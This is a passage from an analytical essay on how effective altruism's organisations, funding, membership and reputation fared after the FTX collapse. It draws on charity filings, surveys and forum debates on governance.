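Carla Zoe Cremer, a convert to effective altruism, had complained about concentrated funding almost a year before the collapse. In *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021, she and Luke Kemp, who also studied global catastrophes, argued that existing ways of studying human extinction were not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). In a version published as a book chapter, they called the dominant view "techno-utopian" (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They argued that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share, and that it suits elites who themselves contribute to the risk.

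Cremer and Kemp said their paper went through 28 drafts and more than 20 reviewers. They said some senior researchers tried to stop its publication because they feared losing grants if it offended the main funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified, but they pointed out that it was harmful either way because people who expect punishment keep quiet. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, publish how funders reached their decisions and let members influence where money went. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about their experience and would like to fund serious criticism of effective altruism's ideas.

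About ten members published a longer attack in January 2023, an anonymous essay of more than 20,000 words called "Doing EA Better". They had written most of it before FTX fell. Most of them lived on short-term grants or savings, and they expected that signing it would harm their careers. They described a movement with no official leader in which a few people, many of them friends, housemates or partners, controlled the grants, conferences, publicity and boards. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, another of the movement's grantmakers, had disclosed that some grants went to housemates and friends of the people awarding them. The fund promised stricter rules, but "Doing EA Better" reported that it then seemed to have stopped publishing such disclosures.

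The essay's best argument was about planning. Effective altruists look for the option with the highest expected return, which works well for malaria, where conditions are fairly stable and the evidence is good. Engineers and disaster planners who face deep uncertainty usually prefer arrangements that work tolerably well whatever happens, with spare capacity and parts that can fail separately. Relying on two technology fortunes to support one cluster of organisations had a high expected return, but it left little spare capacity and little separation between the parts. The essay quoted Tyler Cowen: "Hardly anyone associated with Future Fund saw the existential risk to… Future Fund".

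They proposed that staff run their own organisations and that assemblies of members chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations. They also suggested that funders award some grants by lottery among applications that passed a basic check. They wanted large strategic choices put to the membership, such as MacAskill's attempt to bring Bankman-Fried into Musk's purchase of Twitter. Hardly anyone had discussed that attempt, which might have used up a great deal of money that Bankman-Fried had promised to good causes.

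The essay's own evidence suggests that wider decision-making probably would not have helped with Bankman-Fried himself. In 2022 the movement held a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and an entry that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires won nothing. A related comment gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and members voted it down so heavily that its writer eventually deleted it. An assembly chosen by lot that summer would probably have accepted his money gladly. It might have been more cautious about spending it, since ordinary members had been uneasy about the flights and dinners for months.

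### Could members have a vote?

Moskovitz, whose money was at stake, took the idea seriously. In the comments on *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a forum post replying to such proposals, he said that he disliked having the responsibility. His difficulty was deciding who should get a vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since set up an organisation that favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought the only good ways to define the voters were by where they live or by including the whole world.

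Any looser definition invites capture. For example, people will open forum accounts if those accounts carry votes over hundreds of millions of dollars. Moskovitz did not think a membership fee would deter them enough, and mentioned a near-takeover of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, in 2015. He also thought votes would favour popular causes over neglected ones, citing the top-rated fund on Giving What We Can's website, which was for climate change. The fund's manager disagreed, arguing that there may be neglected opportunities in climate because its funding follows one mainstream vision so closely.

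Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy objected on different grounds. He argued that if people have a right to a say over money that affects them, so do the families in Kenya who sleep under the bed nets, and it would be odd to limit that right to a self-selected group of mostly young graduates. This objection doesn't answer critics who argue that many people make better decisions than a few. Berger accepted their reasoning more readily, but thought it supported more regrantors and forecasting contests, not necessarily votes.

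A commenter who had given up a better-paid career went further, arguing that some members own part of the money. Many effective altruists, the commenter wrote, had divided the work, so that some earned money while others did poorly paid work on the cause, each trusting the other to keep the bargain. The earners can change their minds at any time, but the others cannot get back the years they spent. Nobody wrote the bargain down, however, and a bankruptcy court would not have recognised it.

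Others proposed smaller experiments, such as letting members vote on a modest pot of money, or on grants that Open Philanthropy had only just rejected or accepted, and comparing the results under different voting rules. Moskovitz liked the idea of an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would normally defer to the board. *Debate Poll*, a proposal on the forum, suggests a society of effective altruists that would elect some of its leaders, as Rotary and Lions clubs do. People who pay a fee or work for the movement could vote.

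A society of that kind would have given ordinary pledgers what they most lacked in 2022, a standing that did not depend on a grantmaker's opinion of them, but it would not have paid anyone's salary after FTX collapsed that November.

### Is relying on a few donors unusual?

Relying on a few very rich people is common in philanthropy. By MacAskill's figures, the Gates Foundation gave away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, and its money came from Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett. Few critics think it should refuse that money until it has many smaller donors. A new cause also has to start with whoever believes in it, and in 2015 hardly anyone outside the movement would pay for research on the risks of advanced AI.

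Some of the movement's organisations had spread their risk. GiveWell received money from many individual donors as well as from Open Philanthropy. In accounts signed in August 2023, Effective Ventures Foundation reported that its projects had found other money or cut their plans, and that its remaining donors could support all its activities.

The Gates Foundation differs from the Future Fund mainly in having an endowment, money that belongs to the foundation and that the founders cannot take back. If Microsoft failed, the foundation's grants would continue. The Future Fund had only Bankman-Fried's promise and the cash he had sent. An endowment is perhaps the plainest example of institutional crystallisation, because it turns one person's enthusiasm into an income that other people can count on. Bankman-Fried's advisers could have pressed him for one while he was rich. It would have protected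 grantees if the cryptocurrency market had fallen or he had lost interest. But he would probably have funded it through Alameda, and the creditors would then have tried to recover that money too.

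## What happened to the organisations after the collapse?

The FTX Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, and nobody replaced them. Effective Ventures survived, but it repaid $26.8 million, spent 17 months under investigation and decided during the investigation to break itself up. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy carried on much as before.

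### The end of the Future Fund

In their resignation notice, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants. They thought the Fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. They apologised, gave grantees an email address and said they were looking for ways to help in a personal capacity. The Fund had no endowment, so they could offer little else.

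Grantees still waiting for money had to find it elsewhere. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose Future Fund grants had stopped, though its own resources had shrunk as Facebook's share price fell.

Grantees who had already received their money were afraid of losing it. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company sue to recover gifts it made while insolvent, generally in the two years before the bankruptcy, because the company was giving away money it owed to others. These "clawbacks" can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong and has already spent the money.

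### Effective Ventures and the regulator

On 19 November the British half of Effective Ventures reported itself to the Charity Commission. The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and two of its five trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The other trustees kept them out of all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

The trustees also had to decide what to do with the money. In Britain it is an offence to deal with property one suspects to be the proceeds of crime, so a charity could commit an offence by spending such money or by returning it. The trustees set the money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", a clearance that protects people who report their suspicions before acting. The agency granted it.

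The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December, which allowed it to demand information from the trustees and third parties, and it did so several times. When the inquiry became public at the end of January 2023, the Commission said there was no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees so far, according to Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023).

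The Charity Commission published its findings on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse and had met their legal duty to protect the charity's property. It was more critical of how they had run the charity before the collapse, especially its handling of conflicts of interest and its financial controls, but thought they had since fixed these problems. Amy Spiller, its head of investigations, said the charity was "on a surer footing for the future". The only corrective measure the Commission took was to give formal advice in January 2024, including on how to strengthen the charity's safeguarding policies. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing.

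The inquiry was narrower than some members had hoped. The Commission examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's assets and governed it properly, but not whether the movement's leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried. The law firm Mintz had also left that question largely unanswered in public. The Commission does not regulate American charities, and the American half of Effective Ventures had received most of the FTX money.

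### Giving back $26.8 million

After Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023, both charities announced settlements with the FTX estate. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* puts the total at $26,786,503, equal to everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's report gave $4,246,503, and habryka, in *habryka's quick takes*, thought the two statements directly conflicted. Both figures could be correct if the Commission counted only the British charity, which is the one it regulates. The American charity's share would then be $22,540,000, and such a round number suggests this explanation is right.

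The settlement was fairly light for the British charity, which returned roughly what it had set aside in November 2022. But it could have left the two charities in serious difficulty by using up most of their combined free reserves, which had been £25.9 million (about $31 million) in June 2022. Effective Ventures said it paid entirely with FTX's own money and with gifts whose donors supported this use, so its projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. Without the earlier donors' agreement, the settlement might have come out of the budgets of projects that had never taken anything from Bankman-Fried.

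### New trustees with similar ties

Beckstead and MacAskill resigned as trustees during the inquiry. A third trustee resigned over the safeguarding incident that the charity had reported in February 2023. Claire Zabel, who worked for Open Philanthropy, left in March 2024. By June 2025, none of the five people who were trustees in November 2022 remained. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists their successors as Lincoln Quirk, who joined in May 2023, and Eli Rose and Patrick Gruban, who joined in early 2024. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), Howie Lempel left as chief executive in December 2023 and Rob Gledhill took over in January 2024.

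The new board works under better rules. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) describes a register of conflicts of interest that the legal team keeps up to date. Every board meeting opens with a request to declare conflicts, and new trustees receive training on them. A written scheme sets out which decisions the board has delegated to staff.

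The board's connections to funders and grantees changed less. Rose works for Open Philanthropy, as Zabel did, and has significant influence over some of its grants to the charity's projects. Gruban used to co-direct Effective Altruism Germany, which received £425,508 from the charity that year, though he took no part in approving the funding. The board has three members, fewer than the five the Charity Governance Code recommended, but this matters less because the charity is preparing to close.

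The British charity also relies more heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy gave 63 per cent of the grants and donations it received in the year to June 2025 (£7.1 million of £11.2 million), up from 47 per cent the year before. Some of the increase may reflect which projects had left. The trustees expected Open Philanthropy to give "ample warning" if it decided to stop funding a project, which is reasonable to expect unless a funder goes bankrupt.

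### The break-up

In November 2023 Effective Ventures' British trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation. Effective Ventures said that sharing a legal structure had made projects easier to launch, but that FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious. It expected the separation to take one to two years.

| Project | What it does | Left Effective Ventures |
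|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Runs the 10 per cent pledge | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research and training on AI policy | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Research on how to handle very rapid progress in AI | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Online programmes for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |
| EA Funds | Passes on donors' gifts in four cause areas | Joined the Centre on 1 July 2025, still inside Effective Ventures |
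| Centre for Effective Altruism | Conferences, the online forum, support for groups | In early 2026 it aimed to leave by the middle of the year |

Each organisation that left needed new legal bodies, boards and payrolls, often in more than one country. Giving What We Can set up charities in Britain and the United States and was waiting for charitable status in Canada. 80,000 Hours (2025) created a company to run its website, podcast and advice service, and a charity to take donations and own its intellectual property. It told users that its services would not change, although it had recently decided to focus on careers that could help AI go well.

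The reorganisation was harder on grant applicants. EA Funds announced that it would pause new grant recommendations in June and July 2025 while it prepared to leave with the Centre. Applications submitted after 9 May would not be processed until at least August. The two merged on time but did not leave.

Giving What We Can's money is no longer exposed to legal claims against 80,000 Hours, as it was under the old arrangement, whose main legal weakness was this shared risk. People still move between the organisations about as much as before. Seven people sit on 80,000 Hours' two boards, and when it announced them, four worked for Open Philanthropy, Effective Ventures, or one of Effective Ventures' current or former projects. They know the work well, and new charities often recruit trustees this way, but it leaves the organisation with few people who would notice a problem that the whole movement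 had missed.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre has taken the longest to leave Effective Ventures. Its first target was July 2025, but by early 2026 it was the only project left there. When someone on the forum asked why it still needed to move, the Centre replied that the existing structure, with one charity on each side of the Atlantic, needed two chief executives, while a new one designed for the Centre would need only one.

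Zachary Robinson, who had announced the FTX settlement for Effective Ventures, became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in early 2024. The board had been open to a change of direction during its search. According to the Centre's *Stewardship*, Robinson's team decided not to wind the organisation down, break it up or rename it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism then grew from 42 staff at the end of 2024 to 66 a year later, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), though 13 of the new people had come from Effective Ventures and EA Funds. Its operations team grew from 5 to 16 because the Centre now had to do the accounting, legal and personnel work that Effective Ventures used to do. Spending on the Centre's existing activities rose by only 0.4 per cent.

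Recruiting people to speak for effective altruism was harder. The Centre began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and wanted seven by the end of the year, but had three after five hires and three departures. It thought the damage to the movement's reputation, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous. In November 2026 AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism, so by then the movement was on the defensive about AI as well as FTX. The same month Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported considerable uproar after Manifund, the charitable funding platform, hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud, as an administrator.

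The forum stayed open throughout, and the Centre still runs it. Activity there fell for two years, then stabilised in the year to June 2025.

In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the Centre for Effective Altruism admitted that the merger went against the policy of decentralisation. It acknowledged that projects competing with its own programmes might find it harder to get money from a fund it controlled, but argued that EA Funds was more likely to survive inside a larger organisation than alone. Each fund's donations remain restricted to that fund, and EA Funds may not pay the Centre's running costs. Open Philanthropy was paying for EA Funds' operations but not its grants.

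EA Funds' main weakness was probably a shortage of managers. Its Animal Welfare Fund had a full-time head and was raising more money. The other three funds relied on part-time managers, and the new director wrote on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2026 that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. The director was still looking for a full-time head for the fund that supports the movement's infrastructure. This was an ordinary leadership problem that could have arisen without FTX.

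### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey on 1 April 2022 and completed its sale on 11 November 2025. The charity's 2025 accounts combine the abbey with another property sold that year. Subtracting the other property's cost leaves £15,046,455 for the abbey. Effective Ventures (2025) gives the sale price as £6 million, so the charity got back about 40 per cent of the abbey's recorded cost.

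Open Philanthropy had supported the purchase of the manor house with £17 million, none of it from cryptocurrency, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). *The sad decline of effective altruism* put the loss at $12 million, which is about right, and suggested that the house had seen very little use. Effective Ventures held conferences there until it closed the project in the year to June 2024. It agreed with its main funder that the team had run the project well, but that events beyond anyone's control had pushed the project below the standard for further funding.

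In summer 2024 the charity tried to sell the abbey for the price it had paid. Property advisers then told it that demand for country estates had weakened, and it cut the guide price sharply. Some members suspected that embarrassment had made it sell too soon, but the abbey had already spent 18 months on the market. Running costs were about £280,000 a year, and £6 million invested at 4 per cent would earn another £240,000, so the price would have had to rise by nearly 9 per cent a year to make waiting worthwhile. Effective Ventures said it would rather put its energy into its projects than hold on and speculate on property prices.

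The charity was unlucky with the property market, but it had also taken a risk by buying a large historic house and relying on one funder, Open Philanthropy, to cover the running costs. The collapse of FTX probably made that funder's approval harder to keep, because many more groups were asking it for money.

### Who came through, and why

| Organisation | Legal position in November 2022 | Main source of money | What went wrong | State in 2026 |
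|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | Part of FTX's philanthropy | Bankman-Fried | Dependence on one donor | Closed |
| Effective Ventures | Two charities housing many projects | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy | Law and finance, then leadership | Preparing to close |
| Wytham Abbey | Project of Effective Ventures | Open Philanthropy | Dependence on one donor, and a poor investment | Sold |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Project of Effective Ventures | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Legal exposure, a damaged reputation | Larger than in 2024 |
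| 80,000 Hours | Project of Effective Ventures | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Legal exposure | Independent |
| Giving What We Can | Project of Effective Ventures | Donors, Open Philanthropy among them | Legal exposure | Independent |
| GiveWell | Its own charity | Individual donors, Moskovitz and Tuna | Little | Still operating |
| Open Philanthropy | Independent | Moskovitz and Tuna | Falling value of its donors' shares | Still operating, as Coefficient Giving |

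GiveWell and Open Philanthropy each had their own board, their own legal identity and donors whose money did not come from FTX. The independent funding mattered most for their survival. 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can had no legal identity of their own in 2022. Becoming separate organisations took Giving What We Can about nine months and 80,000 Hours more than a year, but both kept working because other donors funded them. Even as a sound charity with an independent board, the Future Fund would have run out of money when FTX collapsed.

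Relying on one donor did not by itself make a funder collapse, though. Open Philanthropy relied on Moskovitz and Tuna almost as heavily as the Future Fund relied on Bankman-Fried, yet it recommended more grants in 2022 than in 2021 despite the fall in Facebook's shares. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had shrunk, but much of Bankman-Fried's had never belonged to him. A grantee choosing between the two funders in early 2022 could not have known this.

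GiveWell's record is weaker evidence of its strength than it appears. The critic who wrote about the movement's decline thought GiveWell was perhaps the only effective altruist organisation to have escaped it, and credited its rigour and focus on global poverty. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives. But Bankman-Fried gave little to global health, so the collapse never tested GiveWell as it tested groups working on pandemics or AI.

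Some closures after 2022 were not a result of FTX's collapse. Effective Ventures shared its Oxford offices with two university research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, and both have since closed. In 2020, two years before the collapse, Oxford's philosophy faculty had already stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring staff or raising money.

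The organisations also kept most of their staff, which suggests that their rewards were strong enough to hold people. According to Open Charities, Effective Ventures had 49 employees in the year to June 2022 and 102 in the following year, which included the collapse. The number reached 109 in the year to June 2024 and fell to 68 a year later, as whole projects left with their staff. Some of the early growth must have come from hiring before November 2022, but existing staff mostly seem to have kept their jobs, because Open Philanthropy and other donors went on paying their salaries.

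## Did members, donations and influence decline after 2022?

Recruitment to effective altruism fell sharply in 2023 and had only partly recovered by 2025. Donations through some of the movement's own channels dipped too, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who kept giving. Many members who stayed stopped using the name in public. Few outsiders noticed, because only 1 or 2 per cent of American adults know what effective altruism is.

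### Pledges and donations

The 10 per cent pledge is the closest thing effective altruism has to a membership roll. According to Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together*, 600 people took it in 2023 and almost 900 in 2024. Max Klijnstra, who works on the organisation's outreach, reports 1,080 new pledges for 2025 and a target of about 1,500 for 2026.

This growth started from a very low point. A member who compiled the movement's public figures in October 2023 found that monthly pledges that year were about 70 per cent below 2022 levels. If the drop was that large for all of 2023, about 2,000 people pledged in 2022, and pledges in 2025 recovered to little more than half that number.

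The total number of pledgers still grew. It had just reached 8,000 when FTX collapsed, and Giving What We Can's *August News* later announced 10,000 active pledgers, a total it would have reached around mid-2025 at these rates of joining. But the total can rise even as people stop donating, because they don't necessarily tell anyone.

Many pledgers seem to stop giving. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time. The pledge has never required people to report their donations, so some who recorded nothing might still have been giving, but when Giving What We Can surveyed them it found no meaningful sign that most were. Its earlier evaluation had suggested that growing gifts from those who stayed more than made up for the drop-outs, which was some evidence against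 the theory that people need private rewards to stay. The new estimate weakens that evidence.

Friends still matter for recruitment. Referrals from friends and family were Giving What We Can's largest identifiable source of growth in 2024, and about one in seven new pledgers in 2025 signed up at effective altruism conferences.

Pledgers and other donors recorded more than $80 million of gifts in 2024. Donations through EA Funds fell at first, and in the first nine months of 2023 they were 23 per cent below the same months of 2022 and 57 per cent below those of 2021, an exceptionally good year. The fraud doesn't explain the whole fall, because lower technology share and cryptocurrency prices had also made some donors poorer. But the timing suggests that FTX contributed. Over the previous five years, the number of people giving through EA Funds had risen by an average of 36 per cent from November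 to December. In December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, it rose by 6 per cent.

At least one of its four funds has since done very well. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. All these sums are small compared with the grants of Open Philanthropy, which recommended over $650 million in 2022 alone. The pledgers' recorded gifts come to about an eighth of that, so the movement's causes could withstand a bad year for pledges far more easily than the loss of Moskovitz and Tuna's funding.

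### Conferences, the forum and student groups

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 10 per cent pledges | About 2,000 (inferred) | 600 | Almost 900 | 1,080 | Whether people go on to give |
| People at the London EA Global conference | – | About 1,500 | About 1,400 | 1,596 | Demand, because organisers choose whom to admit |
| Different people at any EA Global | – | – | 2,294 | 2,943 | Demand, for the same reason |
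| Forum users who logged in | – | – | 11,318 | 11,419 | How much they read or wrote |
| Graduates of introductory courses at supported student groups | – | – | About 760 | About 935 | Groups without the Centre's support |
| Responses to the movement's survey | 3,567 | – | 2,078 | – | The movement's size, because publicity for the survey varies |

The strongest evidence of recovery comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which groups people by how involved they are. In 2025 every level grew by 20 to 25 per cent, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent, after two years of moderate decline (CEA, February 2026). The number of people who took a first step, such as attending an introductory event or reading several pages of the website, rose from 47,000 to 58,000. At the most involved level, CEA estimates that about 2,700 people who had recently used its programmes held jobs it considers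 high-impact, up from 2,250, though this estimate is partly a projection because the supply of data broke down in November.

Some of the percentages CEA reports are wrong, though its raw numbers still show growth. It reports a 20 per cent rise in attendance at EAGx conferences, which are locally organised, but its own figures show a rise from 2,866 to 3,238, or 13 per cent. It also reports 135 per cent growth in highly engaged members at one set of student groups, but the number rose from about 200 to about 275, or 38 per cent.

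A more serious problem is that these figures partly reflect how much the Centre organised and promoted. It supported nine of its small "EA Summits" in 2025, compared with three in 2024, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, so the average summit was slightly smaller. It also relaunched the website and advertised EA Global more heavily. The forum, which had no comparable expansion, grew by 1 per cent, and the number of people who read at least 20 posts and wrote something themselves fell from 1,809 to 1,798. The Centre's like-for-like spending hardly rose, so higher spending alone does not explain the growth. But a reader of the February post pointed out that one good year means little until we know how much these numbers usually vary.

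By mid-2023, 2,695 people had attended that year's EA Global conferences, with one in Boston still to come, according to the Centre's mid-year update. The three conferences in 2024 drew 2,870 people in total, so annual attendance probably fell. It rose in 2025, and according to *A reflection on EA Global*, that June's London conference was the largest yet.

CEA also cut the cost of its conferences from about $2,000 per person in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, partly by dropping the Saturday and Sunday dinners and reducing the snacks. Attendees paid 16 per cent of the costs, up from under 5 per cent the year before, yet they were slightly more likely than in 2023 to say they would recommend the event. People kept coming when they got less and paid more, which is useful evidence in the argument members had in 2022 about free spending. The dinners seem to have mattered less to them than meeting one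 another, although CEA planned to give more travel grants in 2025.

The Centre says the conferences grew without a lower bar for admission, though in late 2024 its events team had adjusted the bar to let in people with useful skills who were not yet deeply involved. Both could be true, but attendees in 2025 may have been less committed than those in 2022, and attendance figures wouldn't show this.

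Student groups are easier to lose. The Centre's support programme for new university groups had 26 groups and 33 organisers in mid-2023, so most groups had only one organiser and could disappear when that person graduated. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania whose organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety" by 2024. Hazem Hassan, a student who arrived hoping to join, found nobody in the group's online chat and restarted the group himself. The Centre has helped to revive groups elsewhere, including one at Stanford. Attendance at introductory events in its pilot programme for selected universities rose from 205 to 638 in 2025.

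By late 2026 the movement was holding events on every inhabited continent. Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences* listed six EAGx conferences and eight summits between August and December, in cities including Lusaka, Istanbul and Santiago.

### What members thought

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, added questions about FTX to its survey of the movement in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. Their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 31 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

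Respondents blamed the institutions more than the ideas. The crisis had given 58 per cent concerns about central organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, but only 25 per cent had new concerns about effective altruism's principles. The most engaged members worried more than others about the organisations and their leaders, and less about the philosophy. For most respondents, the crisis damaged their confidence in the movement's leaders and their willingness to be publicly associated with it. The theory that conviction is an unreliable reward predicts instead that a disgraced donor would damage people's belief in the cause.

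A smaller survey a year later, run from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 with 398 respondents, found that satisfaction had not recovered. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* gives an average of 6.77 out of 10, against 6.99 shortly after the collapse. One reader remarked that 6.77 isn't very good for a community people choose to belong to. Trust in the Centre and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. About 41 per cent of respondents thought the movement had a leadership vacuum and 22 per cent disagreed. Over the year, 39 per cent had become less involved and 29 per cent more.

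By then FTX was one complaint among several. Of the respondents who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 22 per cent called the choice of causes very important and 20 per cent said the same of leadership, the two most common answers. Only 13 per cent named FTX, and fewer than 1 per cent named Wytham Abbey. People tend to mention recent events, so these answers probably understate the collapse's effect.

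Average satisfaction was 7.11 in the next full survey, in 2024, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. These differences are small enough to be chance. However, the average may hide some turnover, because people who had joined before 2010 averaged 6.25 and those who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55. If dissatisfied long-standing members leave and more satisfied newcomers replace them, the average can stay level while the movement loses experience.

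Only 2,078 people answered that survey, 42 per cent fewer than in 2022. The drop may not mean that membership shrank, because the 2020 survey had only 2,166 valid responses and 2022 may have been the unusual year. One reader suspected that left-wing members had left because of the scandals, since a smaller share of respondents now placed themselves on the left. Rethink Priorities checked this by following individuals from one survey to the next. About 77 per cent of the left-wing respondents of 2022 did not reappear, slightly more than the 73 per cent of the centre-left and 74 per cent of the centrists. Many of these people had presumably just skipped a long questionnaire. About a quarter of the left-wing respondents who returned had moved to the centre-left.

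### Leaving the cause or dropping the name

In the December 2023 survey, 31 per cent of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Far fewer had stopped donating to effective altruist projects altogether (2.5 per cent, about ten people) or working on them (4.3 per cent).

The people most likely to have stopped donating are also the least likely to fill in a survey, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. If people who had stopped were only a fifth as likely to respond as those who hadn't, the true share who had stopped would be about 11 per cent rather than 2.5 per cent. That would still be well below the share who had stopped using the name, but it would mean that a significant part of the movement had left.

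Members used the word "adjacent" for people who shared the movement's ideas and friends but denied being effective altruists. On 1 April 2025 one of the Centre's staff made fun of the habit in a forum post, which became one of the highest-rated in the forum's history. A job candidate told the staff member that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put effective altruism on her CV, but that the post had embarrassed her into applying. In a report, the Centre took this as a sign that people were becoming willing to use the name again. This is only an anecdote, and the Centre also said in the report that the name was still putting off some people it wanted to hire.

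Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving is poor evidence of a retreat from effective altruism, since the old name didn't mention the movement either. The names of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can have never mentioned it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the most to gain from a new name, kept its own.

Some departures from effective altruism could have happened without the FTX fraud. The organisers who left Penn's student group to work on AI safety left the community but kept working on its cause. Effective altruism had helped build a professional field that could now offer careers and companionship, which the theory counts as private benefits, so a student worried about AI no longer needed the movement. Others left because they disliked how the movement treated them. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto group, found the ideas interesting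 but resigned because, she told 34th Street Magazine, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

### What the public knows

Twelve per cent of American adults say they have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent say they have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase Rethink Priorities made up to detect false claims of recognition. In its survey of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, only 1 to 2 per cent could explain effective altruism in their own words, even roughly. The result was much the same in its previous survey, of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024.

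Among those who really knew of the movement in 2025, roughly a hundred people at most, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent negative. *Pulse 2024*, the report on the first wave, found 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative among the best-informed respondents, but there were too few people for Rethink Priorities to tell whether opinion had really improved. People who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism about a point lower than people who had not. FTX may not explain the whole gap, because people who follow news about financial fraud will have read other criticism as well.

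Public awareness of the scandal is fading. The share of adults who had heard of FTX fell from 19 to 16 per cent between the two waves, and 20 per cent knew of Bankman-Fried. But the Centre was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX that it expected in 2026. If the series is popular, it could easily become the first thing many people learn about the movement.

Public opinion is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a movement that recruits at a few universities and works with specialists can matter a good deal without being well known. In May 2026 a team from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing and AI, went to EA Global in London and met people from the World Bank and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The team called the conference a "key event" on its website, so at least some outside institutions were willing to be seen there.

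### Decline or recovery?

Whether effective altruism has declined depends on the starting point. It has grown since 2023, but pledges are still well below their 2022 level. That year was unusual because the Future Fund was handing out money and MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*. Monthly visits to the movement's home page rose from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October, before the collapse. The page that introduces effective altruism to beginners, however, had been losing visitors since February. Some of the fall in 2023 would therefore have happened anyway, once the money and publicity ran out.

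This objection applies less to the email newsletter because it had grown steadily since 2020, by about 290 subscribers a month. After November 2022 it stopped growing for roughly two years. Both this interruption and the later recovery look real, as the newsletter began to grow again in 2025 and had nearly 64,000 subscribers in early 2026.

Some people who describe a decline are talking mainly about the movement's priorities and its treatment of members, rather than its size. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by an early pledger who co-organised a student group in the mid-2010s, argues that the movement gave up a humble concern for the world's poorest people in favour of longtermism and then AI, and was already losing its way by 2016. That year a representative of a body set up to support local groups advised the organisers to make fellow students feel that their worth depended on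 their commitment to effective altruism. More subscribers would not answer this complaint, and might make the problem worse. A reader made the same objection under the Centre's growth report, and suggested finding out why the community was unwell before recruiting more members.

The essay is less convincing in its claim that longtermism produced nothing new because scholars were already writing about pandemics and asteroids. A movement can be useful by paying for work that others only recommend. Open Philanthropy gave $40 million to Johns Hopkins University and other institutions for pandemic preparedness in the years before COVID-19.

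Another long-standing member argued in 2023 that the movement should shrink. The member said that effective altruism's name and student groups attracted impressionable people and put them in vulnerable positions, and that separate professional communities for AI safety, animal welfare or global health would do the same work with less danger. A critic replied that people who share the ideas would soon find one another and start another movement. The Penn group fits both predictions, since its organisers left for a profession and a newcomer then rebuilt it.

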